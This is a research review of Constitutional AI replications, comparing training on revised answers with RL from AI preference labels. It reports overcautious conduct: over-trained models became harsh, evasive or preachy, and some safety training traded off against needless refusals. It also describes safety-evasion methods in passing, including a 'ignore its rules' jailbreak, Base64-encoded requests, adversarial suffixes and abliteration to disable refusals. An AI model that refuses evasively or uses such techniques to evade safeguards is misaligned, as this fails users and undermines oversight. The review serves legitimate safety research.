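Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) came closest to the missing run a year later, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They left out the supervised stage to keep their comparison of three preference models clean, and started RL from a snapshot of a 175-billion-parameter helpful-only model taken partway through its training.

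One of the three preference models closely followed the 2022 recipe. It learned from 97,706 AI labels of harm, made with the original principles and chain of thought, and an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons. The partly trained helpful-only model wrote the answers for the AI to compare, so revisions played no part in this step either. (The paper still calls the resulting model RL-CAI, which is confusing.)

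The model's absolute harm score fell steadily during RL. The other two models' scores also fell, although their AI labels were based on a short list of principles about what is good for humanity. RL with AI labels can therefore make a model less harmful without any training on revisions, at least at this size.

The experiment doesn't show what the supervised stage adds, because Kundu and colleagues didn't train a matching model from SL-CAI. Their model was also more than three times the size of the 2022 models, and a larger model might more often write a good refusal unprompted and so benefit less from the supervised stage. In addition, their starting model had already learned to be an assistant from human feedback, whereas a pretrained model would have had to learn that during RL.

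### Random errors do less damage in labels than in revisions

Both stages trained on AI output that nobody had checked. The supervised stage fine-tuned the model to reproduce each revision word for word, while in the reinforcement learning stage each label only slightly shifted the scores of a preference model trained on many thousands of labels.

Suppose the feedback model gives answer A a probability *t* of being the less harmful one. The preference model learns by minimising

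−*t* log *P* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *P*),

where *P* is its own predicted probability that A is better. The loss is lowest when *P* = *t*, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)). A label of 99% asks for a gap of 4.6 points, one of 60% asks for 0.4, and one of 50% asks for no gap at all.

A "soft" label keeps the feedback model's probability, while a "hard" label rounds it to 0 or 1. Without chain of thought, soft labels gave much better results. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the probabilities were well calibrated. If so, many of the wrong labels would have been close to 50% and had little effect. Revisions aren't weighted this way, so a dubious revision counts as much in fine-tuning as an excellent one.

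Chain of thought made the soft labels poorly calibrated. After reasoning to an answer, the feedback model gave that answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was good. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, lowering anything above 60% to 60% and raising anything below 40% to 40%. Clamping to between 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

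Clamping doesn't correct any errors, since it shrinks right and wrong labels alike. The correction comes from averaging. Suppose the feedback model picks the wrong answer in 20% of similar comparisons, and every label is clamped to 40% or 60%. The average label for the better answer is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%,

so the preference model still learns to score it higher. RL then pushes the model towards the better answer, and the wrong labels have only weakened the push. A model that imitated revisions with a 20% error rate would tend to reproduce that rate.

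Drawing principles at random added another kind of averaging. Each comparison used only one principle, but the preference model learned from all 16, and Bai and colleagues found that this made its scores notably more robust than using the same principle for every label. Kundu and colleagues suggest that averaging all the principles within each label might work better, but they didn't try it because of the computing it would require.

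### Reinforcement learning exaggerated shared faults

If the preference labels share a bias, RL can make it much worse. A model trained to imitate revisions uses a stock phrase about as often as it appears in them. But if a preference model scores answers containing the phrase slightly higher, RL can teach the model being trained to use it in almost every answer.

Something like this happened to RL-CAI when it was trained too much. It became overly harsh about harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, an over-trained model correctly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

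The reassurance sounds a lot like the supervised stage's principle about answering as a caring friend or therapist would. Perhaps the revisions introduced the style and RL spread it, but Bai and colleagues don't trace its source. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help, judging by samples.

Kundu and colleagues found that their model trained only on AI labels, with no human comparisons of helpfulness, became somewhat evasive after about 250 steps of RL. Adding the helpfulness comparisons prevented this. Some of RL-CAI's good behaviour may therefore come from the human comparisons in its preference data rather than from the revisions or the AI labels.

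### Could better training answers have replaced RL?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI feedback was worth using. At the time, developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on GPT-4's choices between answers. This beat fine-tuning alone, in most cases by a wide margin. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so some of the gain could have come from its greater ability rather than from learning by comparison.

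Sharma and colleagues trained models on the same user prompts in two ways. Some models learned by imitating GPT-4's answers to all of them. Others imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow 805 instructions. Imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the two-step method for every pretrained model they tried, as it did when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing.

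This is surprising, because the two-step models had trained on the preferences of the same model that judged them. Sharma and colleagues offer a toy example with 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. The student does better by copying the teacher than by learning from comparisons of its own answers, because hardly any of those are good. They add that learning from comparisons could work better if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile.

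RL helped Anthropic's model a great deal even though Anthropic had no stronger teacher to copy. Its helpful-only model wrote the revisions and, in the chain-of-thought version, also supplied the labels. Sharma and colleagues' result suggests, on its face, that Anthropic could have stopped after the supervised stage if the revisions had been good enough. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a model may be better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. Sharma and colleagues also tested instruction-following, not harm, and trained on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Anthropic's model kept writing new answers and getting scores for them.

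RL-CAI's large gain over SL-CAI might be due to the strength of RL, but it might also be due to mediocre revisions that left a lot to fix. Training SL-CAI on better revisions and repeating the RL stage would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Bai and colleagues suspected that having SL-CAI write the compared answers helped, because the preference model would train on the sort of answers it would later score. In a smaller experiment, Sharma and colleagues swapped the comparison data of two models. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on its own data and 68.5% after training on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B did slightly better with Mistral's data, winning 47.6% rather than 45.0%. These differences are small, so the choice of writer may not have mattered much in Bai and colleagues' 2022 work either, though Sharma and colleagues' method doesn't use a separate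 preference model, which might score unfamiliar answers less accurately.

### A better start does not always give a better finish

Later researchers have run the kind of comparison missing from the 2022 paper, mostly on other tasks. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model the same 300 steps of RL on airline and retail customer service. Before RL, one version had no fine-tuning, one had imitated a stronger model's work, and one had learned from its own mistakes, which the stronger model had critiqued and corrected.

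Of the three versions, the one trained on critiques finished about 5% ahead of the others on new tasks, and it needed only about 60 steps to match the best result of the version with no fine-tuning. The version trained to imitate the stronger model scored higher during training than the one with no fine-tuning, but did no better on new tasks. A supervised stage can therefore improve both training speed and the final result, or neither, depending on what the model learns from.

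Like the more successful data, Anthropic's revisions corrected a model's mistakes. But the mistakes were the helpful-only model's, not those of the pretrained model that learned from the revisions, and the training text didn't include the critiques. Zeng and colleagues also gave the stronger model the reference solutions, which makes its corrections much more reliable than Anthropic's.

SL-CAI's results may be a poor guide to its contribution to RL-CAI, because a model's scores after fine-tuning can be a weak predictor of its scores after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this relationship on mathematics with hundreds of models. In one set of runs, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Training on short, easy examples raised scores quickly but left less room for RL to improve them. In some cases,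 RL on a fine-tuned model gave a worse result than RL on the original model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that for one small model, the fine-tuning method with the best logic-puzzle scores before RL had the worst afterwards. They attribute this to training text that the model would rarely write itself, because RL then seldom revisits what fine-tuning taught. When they gave less weight to such text, accuracy after RL rose from 13.1% to 38.3% in one case. Anthropic's revisions came from a closely related model, which probably reduced this problem.

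Experiments on safety training are more relevant than those on puzzles, because harmlessness can't be checked against a correct answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful requests, followed by RL. The researchers removed examples with no reasoning but didn't require the rest to be perfectly safe. Light fine-tuning, with a low learning rate and three passes through the data, led to a better balance between safety and needless refusals after RL than heavier fine-tuning did. The heavier fine-tuning had made the model's answers too uniform for RL to explore.

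This supports Anthropic's use of unchecked revisions as a starting point. If RL will produce most of the improvement, the revisions mainly need to include the wanted behaviour often enough, and a few bad ones may not matter. It also fits the researchers' hope that varied revisions would help exploration.

*SAVeR²* (2026) directly tests safety training with and without a supervised warm-up. The model with the warm-up earned higher rewards at all three points measured during RL. This is encouraging, but training rewards can be misleading, as they were for the model that Zeng and colleagues trained to imitate a stronger one.

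RL can also undo what fine-tuning taught. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to ask more questions before deciding on medication refill requests, which improved its handling of high-risk cases. Ordinary RL then raised the average reward but made the model ask fewer questions, and its score on high-risk cases fell from +0.195 to −0.007 by an early checkpoint. An RL variant that gave credit to individual steps kept the score at +0.205 at the same checkpoint.

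Bai and colleagues report RL-CAI's harmlessness as an average over all kinds of red-team conversation. That average could have kept rising even if RL weakened something the revisions had taught about a rarer harm, such as gender bias.

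## Do other models show the same effect?

Other models show at least roughly the same effect. Researchers have repeated the method on several open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the trained models usually gave fewer harmful answers. But most of these researchers report results only for models that had also been through preference training, so it is hard to tell how much the revisions contributed. The best evidence on the supervised stage alone comes from a model that Hugging Face released in 2024 and IBM later tested.

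### Fine-tuning without preference training

Hugging Face rebuilt the method with Mistral 7B, starting from about 42,600 red-team prompts in Anthropic's public data. It fine-tuned the plain pretrained model on half of the revisions, along with Ultrachat, a large set of ordinary helpful conversations. It used the other half for direct preference optimization (DPO), with each revision as the better answer and the original as the worse one.

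The team tested the model before and after DPO. On ten red-team prompts, the model with only supervised fine-tuning avoided harmful content every time. When the team added a "jailbreak" prompt telling the model to ignore its rules, it avoided harmful content five times out of ten. DPO changed neither score. A baseline model trained without the revisions avoided harmful content five times without the jailbreak and once with it.

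With only ten prompts, a model that gave harmful answers a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of giving none. The tie also doesn't show that preference training was useless, because the fine-tuned model already had a perfect score on the ordinary prompts.

Hugging Face describes no check that each revision was less harmful than the original, and some clearly weren't good. In one variation, the team rewrote two principles to ask for sarcastic or humorous refusals. For a question about whether to steal from a convenience store in the morning or at night, one of the resulting revisions mocked the user, then recommended going at night, when fewer people are around. The model fine-tuned on this data still avoided harmful content on nine of the ten prompts.

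Hugging Face's helpfulness results are more doubtful. The team reported that adding revisions raised the model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. In March 2024, a user reported on Hugging Face's public list of software issues that the models didn't reach the published scores, and the issue was still open that June. The reported gain was also small, and Hugging Face thought it probably came from the strength of the model that wrote the revisions. The dispute doesn't affect the safety results.

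### A larger test of the same model

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) studied how the wording of a prompt changes the results of safety tests. Its seven models included Hugging Face's supervised-only model and Zephyr-SFT, both of which began as the plain Mistral 7B. Zephyr-SFT learned from Ultrachat alone, while Hugging Face's model also learned from the revisions.

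Hugging Face's model gave unsafe answers to 22.9% of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, compared with 80.4% for Zephyr-SFT. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed closely with three people on a sample of 52.

Machado and colleagues don't discuss this pair of models. Anthropic's paper had no model trained only on helpful answers, and Zephyr-SFT comes close to being one. The difference between the pair is far too large to be chance, though the two models may also have differed in other training settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising either, because neither model was trained on the unrevised answers.

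The improvement depended on how the request was written. In the test above, each prompt also contained a safety instruction and a request to begin with "Sure here is a" if the model knew the answer. When the researchers kept both and encoded the harmful request in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, Hugging Face's model gave unsafe answers 85.2% of the time, compared with 96.2% for Zephyr-SFT. When they added a string of nonsense chosen to disrupt safety training, Hugging Face's model gave unsafe answers 17% of the time, compared with 85% for Zephyr-SFT.

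The revisions therefore seem to have taught the model to refuse harmful requests written in plain language, even with some nonsense attached. They gave little protection against encoded requests, which is unsurprising because the red-team prompts it trained on were ordinary conversations.

In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 94.2% of 240 requests from HarmBench, another safety test. Supervised fine-tuning in the style of Constitutional AI substantially reduced that rate. For general harms, such as dangerous advice and graphic violence, it fell from 94.4% to between 0% and 11.1%, depending on the version of the model.

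Supervised training on revisions can also make a model worse at critiquing and revising answers. In their *Reflect* experiments, Bell and colleagues had the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1-mini critique and revise new answers, and the results were sometimes worse than with an ordinary instruction-following model. They suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the form of a good answer, including mentioning principles by name, and that this made violations harder for them to detect. If so, a model trained on revisions may be a poor choice to write the next set of revisions.

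### The model that kept saying goodbye

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on the open model Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it answer red-team prompts, critique each answer, and revise it. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of the revised conversations. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each red-team prompt, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

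On a set of harmful requests called HEx-PHI, the final model gave harmful answers 42% of the time, down from 71% for the instruction-following model. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The score dropped by a full point on the second part of each question and by about 0.2 points on the first.

These scores are for the model after DPO, and Zhang reports none for the supervised stage alone. Most of the improvement in safety might have come from the revisions or from GPT-4o's choices.

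The final model also had trouble ending its answers. In Zhang's example, it keeps repeating thanks, offers of more help and "Have a great day! :)". Zhang calls this model collapse, a breakdown that can occur when models train on model-written text. Zhang inspected the training data, found that many revisions contained repeated emojis, and concluded that the model had learned to repeat itself from these revisions.

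This explanation is plausible and fits the averaging argument. But copying repeated emojis is not quite the same as repeating whole sentences, and Zhang didn't train a model without the emojis to see whether the loops went away. DPO could also have caused the loops or made them worse, because Zhang reports them only in the final model. Or perhaps the model never properly learned when to stop writing.

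Two other differences from Anthropic's method could have contributed. Zhang describes fine-tuning on the revisions without mixing in ordinary helpful answers, which may explain some of the lost helpfulness. Llama 3-8B also seems to have learned from its own revisions, unlike SL-CAI.

Zhang argues that larger models are less vulnerable because they are better at telling emojis from meaningful text, and notes that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem. However, Zhang tested only one size of model. Anthropic's model may never have written the repeated emojis, and over-trained RL-CAI models did use stock phrases. Zhang also suggests that self-improvement is an "emergent property", meaning an ability that appears only in sufficiently large models. Showing that would require running the experiment on models of several sizes with equally clean data.

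### Does cleaning the revisions help?

Zhang proposed having a stronger model clean the revisions, and tried it in a 2026 follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis, stray non-English characters and unfinished endings. It also cleaned the pairs of answers for DPO before GPT-4o compared them. In total, it processed about 22,000 responses.

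GPT-4o-mini had instructions to preserve the meaning of every response, so that a refusal stayed a refusal of the same strength. This kept the cleaning from changing which answer was safer, but it also meant the cleaning included no check for harm. If a revision still explained how to rob a bank, the cleaned version was supposed to explain it too.

Training on the cleaned data was stable. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favored GPT-4o's choice rose from 32% to 68%. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, fell from 1.20 to 1.14. Zhang takes this small drop as evidence that the model didn't collapse, since a model stuck in a loop puts almost all its probability on a few tokens.

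That evidence is fairly weak. Most of the training measurements describe how the model scored text it was given, while the loops appeared when it wrote its own answers. A model could learn to score one refusal above another and still fail to end its answer at the right point.

Zhang prepared more direct tests but didn't report results from them. One measures how often an answer repeats runs of *n* words:

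repetition = 1 − (number of different runs) / (total number of runs).

For example, "have a great day have a great day" contains seven two-word runs, four of which are different. Its repetition score is 1 − 4/7, or about 43%. Another test counts the answers that end by repeating an earlier sentence or four-word run.

To find out whether cleaning works, Zhang would need to run these tests on the cleaned model and on one trained the same way without cleaning. The original model isn't a fair comparison, because the follow-up used nearly twice as many pairs for DPO. Zhang would also need to measure harm and helpfulness again, since a model that stops looping isn't necessarily safer.

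Cleaning the pairs could even have removed a useful signal. If one answer looped and the other ended properly, DPO could have trained the model to avoid looping, but not after GPT-4o-mini had cleaned both. Losing that signal may not have mattered much, because GPT-4o was choosing the less harmful answer and might have ignored the loops.

### Direct revisions did better in a multilingual test

Leftover clutter in the revisions may also explain a surprising result in *Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, 2024). Bevan used about 7,000 red-team prompts in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. The answers and revisions came from a version of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, that had its refusals disabled. Bevan then trained the plain pretrained version on a mix of 15% Constitutional AI data and 85% general data.

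Bevan trained one model on critiqued revisions and another on direct revisions, a comparison that Anthropic's 2022 paper doesn't include. Both then went through DPO. GPT-4o judged how these two models and a baseline trained only on the general data answered 600 new red-team prompts.

The baseline gave harmful answers 31% of the time, compared with 25% for the model trained on critiqued revisions and 14% for the model trained on direct revisions. The baseline hadn't been through DPO, so it could have done worse partly because it had less training. The other two models went through the same training steps, and the gap between them is much larger than we would expect from chance in the choice of 600 prompts.

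This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that critiques helped smaller models write better revisions. Bevan suspects the cause is unwanted commentary in the training data. Revisions often began with phrases such as "Sure, here's the revised response:", and did so much more often when the model had written a critique first. Examples in the prompt and simple text filters removed only some of this commentary. The critiques may therefore have done harm by adding commentary to the training data rather than by being wrong, but Bevan didn't test this by training a model on fully cleaned critiqued revisions.

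The average also hid a failure in Filipino, where the model trained on critiqued revisions was more harmful than the baseline. The model trained on direct revisions was less harmful than the baseline. Bevan could not explain the increase in harmfulness.

Bevan trained supervised-only versions of both models but reports no scores for them. The experiment also didn't measure helpfulness, so the safer model might have scored lower partly because it refused too much.

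### Rewriting is not enough without the right principles

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that how much less harmful a model becomes depends on the principles, not just on learning polite, carefully rewritten answers. They trained two copies of Mistral 7B with the same procedure but different constitutions. One constitution included principles about avoiding harmful information and upholding ethical standards, while the other was about clear, detailed and polite answers.

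For each constitution, Mistral-Instruct revised its answers to 2,000 red-team prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the plain Mistral 7B on the revisions and then trained it with DPO. They read each resulting model's answers to 100 new red-team prompts and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained with ethical principles and 37% of answers from the other.

The content of the principles clearly mattered, even though both sets of revision prompts included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. But the two constitutions also guided the preference labels for DPO, so the difference could have arisen in either stage. The researchers didn't test a model without this training, so it's unclear whether the constitution about clarity made the model any safer.

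### Do size and model family matter?

Some models are much better than others at revising harmful answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' refusals with "abliteration", which removes a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Each model then answered 90 HarmBench requests, critiqued its answers and revised them. The researchers didn't train any model on the revisions.

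Harm fell most clearly in the two models based on Llama. The one trained to reason step by step eliminated harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved less, usually because they failed to recognise the harm when writing the critique. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The ordinary Llama model often noticed the problem but only added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

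Abliteration had damaged the models unequally, so Llama's better result doesn't necessarily mean that Constitutional AI suits it better than Qwen. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama's fell by less than a point. Qwen now almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, which would make it a very poor critic. Damage from abliteration is a less convincing explanation for Gemma's result, because its score on the same test fell by only two points, though it lost more on some other tests.

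Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Statutory AI* that Qwen models can revise well. They ran four rounds of Anthropic's critique and revision on 1,000 prompts designed to get past modern safeguards, again without training a model on the results. The share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful fell by about three quarters for Qwen3-VL-30B (from 57.3% to 14.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 62.3% to 14.5%), and by 63% for Mistral 7B (from 80.6% to 29.5%).

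Mistral 7B, the smaller of the two open models, left the most harm behind. Its size may explain this, but it was also older and more heavily compressed, so the result doesn't show that size was the reason. The exact rates also depend on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, Mistral's final rate was 42.8%.

If someone had trained a model on Mistral's final revisions, nearly 30% of the examples would have been harmful, as judged by GPT-5. By the averaging argument, this training could still make a model safer if it would otherwise give harmful answers 80% of the time, but it would make a fairly safe model less safe.

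Choosing a relevant principle seems to have helped more than adding rounds. In the same study, after a single round using relevant articles of the French penal code, 21.8% of Mistral's answers were harmful, compared with 5% or less for each of the other two models. But the instructions for that round were also stricter, so the legal articles may not explain all of the improvement.

Differences between small replications can also be mostly noise. *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, a personal project using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, found almost no benefit from DPO on 42 pairs of original and revised answers. Over ten runs, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 88.75% to 87.92%. Eight earlier runs, made before the author fixed several bugs, had shown improvements of 4% to 71%. The project's supervised training used six human-written answers, so it didn't test learning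 from revisions. But the wide range in the earlier runs is a good reason to be cautious about replications that report a single trained model.

The table lists who wrote the revisions in the main replications, and what the researchers did to check them.

| Study | Model trained or tested | Who wrote the revisions | Any check | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | None reported for harm | Safety before and after DPO; helpfulness |
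| Zhang | Llama 3-8B | The same model after instruction training | None reported | Safety and helpfulness after DPO |
| Zhang's follow-up | Llama 3-8B | An instruction-trained Llama 3-8B | GPT-4o-mini cleaned the text but didn't check for harm | Training curves only |
| Bevan | Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo with refusals disabled | Simple filters for commentary | Safety after DPO |
| Chacón Menke and Tan | Four models, 7–9B | Each model revised its own answers | No training on the revisions | Harm before and after revision |
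| Delage and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-30B | Each model revised its own answers | No training on the revisions | Harm before and after revision |

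## Does the result extend to other tasks and to current training?

The result extends fairly well to tasks where a model can identify what is wrong with an answer and there are many acceptable ways to fix it. It is less reliable on tasks with one right answer, because a model that revises a correct answer can easily make it wrong. Few experiments have trained the same model on both checked and unchecked revisions. The best-matched comparison in this report, on image generation, found at most a small advantage for checking. Anthropic still trains Claude on answers that Claude has rewritten, but its main published study of such training doesn't test whether the rewrites need checking.

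### Why harm is an easy fault to fix

When an answer explains how to shoplift, the fault is visible in the text. It is also easy to fix, since the model only has to remove the advice and decline, and many different refusals would work. A wrong answer to a physics problem, however, can look just like a right one. Finding the error may take as much skill as solving the problem, and most possible changes lead to another wrong answer.

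Revision can also spoil good answers. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers are good, and revision fixes a share *f* of the bad ones and spoils a share *b* of the good ones. The share of good answers afterwards is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

so revising helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*.

Red-team prompts make this condition easy to meet. If only 20% of the first answers are harmless and revision fixes 30% of the rest, the harmless share rises to 24% even if revision spoils every harmless answer. If 90% of the first answers are good, fixing 30% of the rest helps only if revision spoils fewer than one in 30 good answers. Revision probably spoils few harmless answers, because a model told to remove harmful content from a polite refusal is unlikely to add any.

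Some harms are much harder to see. For example, an answer might recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine in a calm and caring tone. The model has to know the right dose to fix it, and a revision that only made the tone kinder would not correct the dose. Anthropic's red-team prompts mostly drew out obvious harms, so its 2022 results are weak evidence about errors like this one.

### Models can turn right answers into wrong ones

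In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback (recounted in Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026). Critics also pointed out that some reported successes had depended on information about the right answer, which a model wouldn't normally have.

More recent results are better, though still mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models could recover from errors researchers inserted into their reasoning, even without being trained as reasoning models. Small models remain less dependable. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, past some point, their accuracy tended to fall as their self-corrections got longer.

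Stav and colleagues asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers with no outside help. The results for one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, depended a lot on the task. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

| Test | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers (BBEH) | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
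| Hard reasoning, multiple choice (BBEH) | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice (HLE) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

In a SAT puzzle, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Checking an answer is much easier than finding one, because the model can put the values into the formula and see whether it holds. When Haiku revised its answers, it fixed nearly three quarters of the wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, it fixed only 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right ones wrong, so revising slightly lowered its accuracy.

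On the expert questions, Haiku changed about three quarters of its right answers, but its score still rose because so few had been right to begin with. Some of this improvement may have come from changing answers at random rather than from correcting mistakes. If each question had five options, random guessing would score 20%, which is higher than Haiku scored before or after revising.

The same pattern appeared within the hard reasoning test. Stav and colleagues had two AI models rate how easily someone could check an answer to each type of question. Revision tended to help more on types rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It helped little or made results worse on types that were hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films.

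Revision can lower scores even on a task with many acceptable answers. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that points a partner to several target words, and many different clues can work. Haiku replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It had no clear fault to correct, so it mostly swapped one reasonable clue for another. The other four models did slightly better after revising their clues.

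Across all five models, revision raised the average score on every test. This differs from the 2023 findings, but Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they thought revision might help. They also didn't compare revising with answering the question again, which would have shown whether seeing the first answer helped.

### Bad critiques hurt more on science questions

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of task directly. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered questions, then revised its answers after a much smaller model criticised them. The two tests were GPQA Diamond, which consists of very hard science questions, and IFEval, which measures whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

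The researchers also tried reusing critiques. For the worst case, they looked for a critique that had led Phi-4 to change a right answer to a wrong one, and for the best case, one that had led it to change a wrong answer to a right one. They then gave Phi-4 that critique with its other answers to the same question. The table gives the share of questions that Phi-4 got right at least once in four attempts.

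| What Phi-4 received | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique and no chance to revise | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| A critique of each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| The best critique, reused | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| A random critique, reused | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| The worst critique, reused | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, revising after the worst critiques was clearly worse than not revising, but it was still about nine points better on the instruction test. A model that has broken a word limit can presumably notice this from the request and its own answer, regardless of the critique. The instruction test result resembles Anthropic's, in which large models removed harmful content about equally well with or without a critique.

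The experiment didn't test Phi-4 revising without a critique, so the gain on instructions may have come mostly from the chance to revise. Kim and colleagues included that test in their writing experiment, where critiques of the wrong draft reduced the benefit of revising but didn't eliminate it.

Jin and colleagues then trained models to answer without a critique as they would have answered after seeing one. They kept a critique only if it met a standard for relevance and usefulness and the revised answer was correct. Phi-4's average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

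The study did not include a model trained on the unfiltered critiques, so it is unclear how much the filter helped. The filter also required a known correct answer, so a developer can't apply it to a request for help with a burglary, where there is no single correct refusal to compare the model's answer with.

### Training with and without a check

Image generation tests checking more directly. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using criticism of its own pictures. For example, the generator receives a request for a photo of two sinks but draws only one. A second model, which can interpret images, flags the missing sink, and the system writes a more detailed request.

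The generator then learns from a slowly updated copy of itself. The copy receives the detailed request, while the generator receives only the original one and learns to match the copy's predictions as the picture is generated, much as in context distillation.

In the checked version, the generator first draws a new picture from the detailed request. The critic compares this picture with the original request, and the researchers keep the example only if the critic finds nothing left to fix. In the unchecked version, they use the detailed request without this check.

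When the revisions were not checked, scores on GenEval, a test of simple objects, colours and positions, rose from 8.96 to 9.42 out of 10 after 160 training steps and to 9.57 after 200. Scores on the harder GenEval2 rose from 6.23 to 6.36, fell to 6.32 at step 160 and finished at 6.45. Scores for writing legible text in pictures fluctuated and fell slightly overall, from 9.40 to 9.37. Wu and colleagues cite the uneven results as a reason to check revisions, but the 0.04-point dip on GenEval2 occurred in a single training run and could easily be noise.

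Their first checked runs did better than the unchecked runs on all three tests, by the tests' own scoring. On GenEval2, for instance, the checked run scored 35.1 out of 100 and the unchecked run 32.4, compared with about 32.6 before training. But the checked run also used three times the learning rate and generated fewer pictures per request, so checking may not explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with a newer generator and the same training settings. The scores are again out of 100 on GenEval2.

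| Training step | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| 80 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| 120 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| 140 | 39.4 | 36.9 |
| 150 | 37.9 | 39.4 |

The unchecked run achieved about 94% of the checked run's gain. The checked run finished 1.4 points ahead, but ten steps earlier it had been 2.6 points behind. A single pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether checking helped, but most of the improvement clearly didn't depend on it.

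The check was also fairly weak, because the same model criticised the first picture and judged the second. If that model couldn't count sinks, it would make the same mistake twice. A person or a better model might have caught more errors and made checking more valuable.

Using a better critic may work as well as adding a check. With the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna as the critic and no check, the older generator scored 0.882 out of 1 on GenEval and 35.5 on GenEval2. The checked runs with the weaker critic scored 0.818 and 35.1. The settings differed here too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

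Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator to reproduce the corrected pictures, which is closer to the supervised stage of Constitutional AI. All the corrected pictures had passed the check, yet the generator got worse. The share of individual requirements that its pictures met fell from 80.7% to 72.5% after 50 steps. In another run with a higher learning rate, it fell from 80.4% to 66.4% after only 20 steps.

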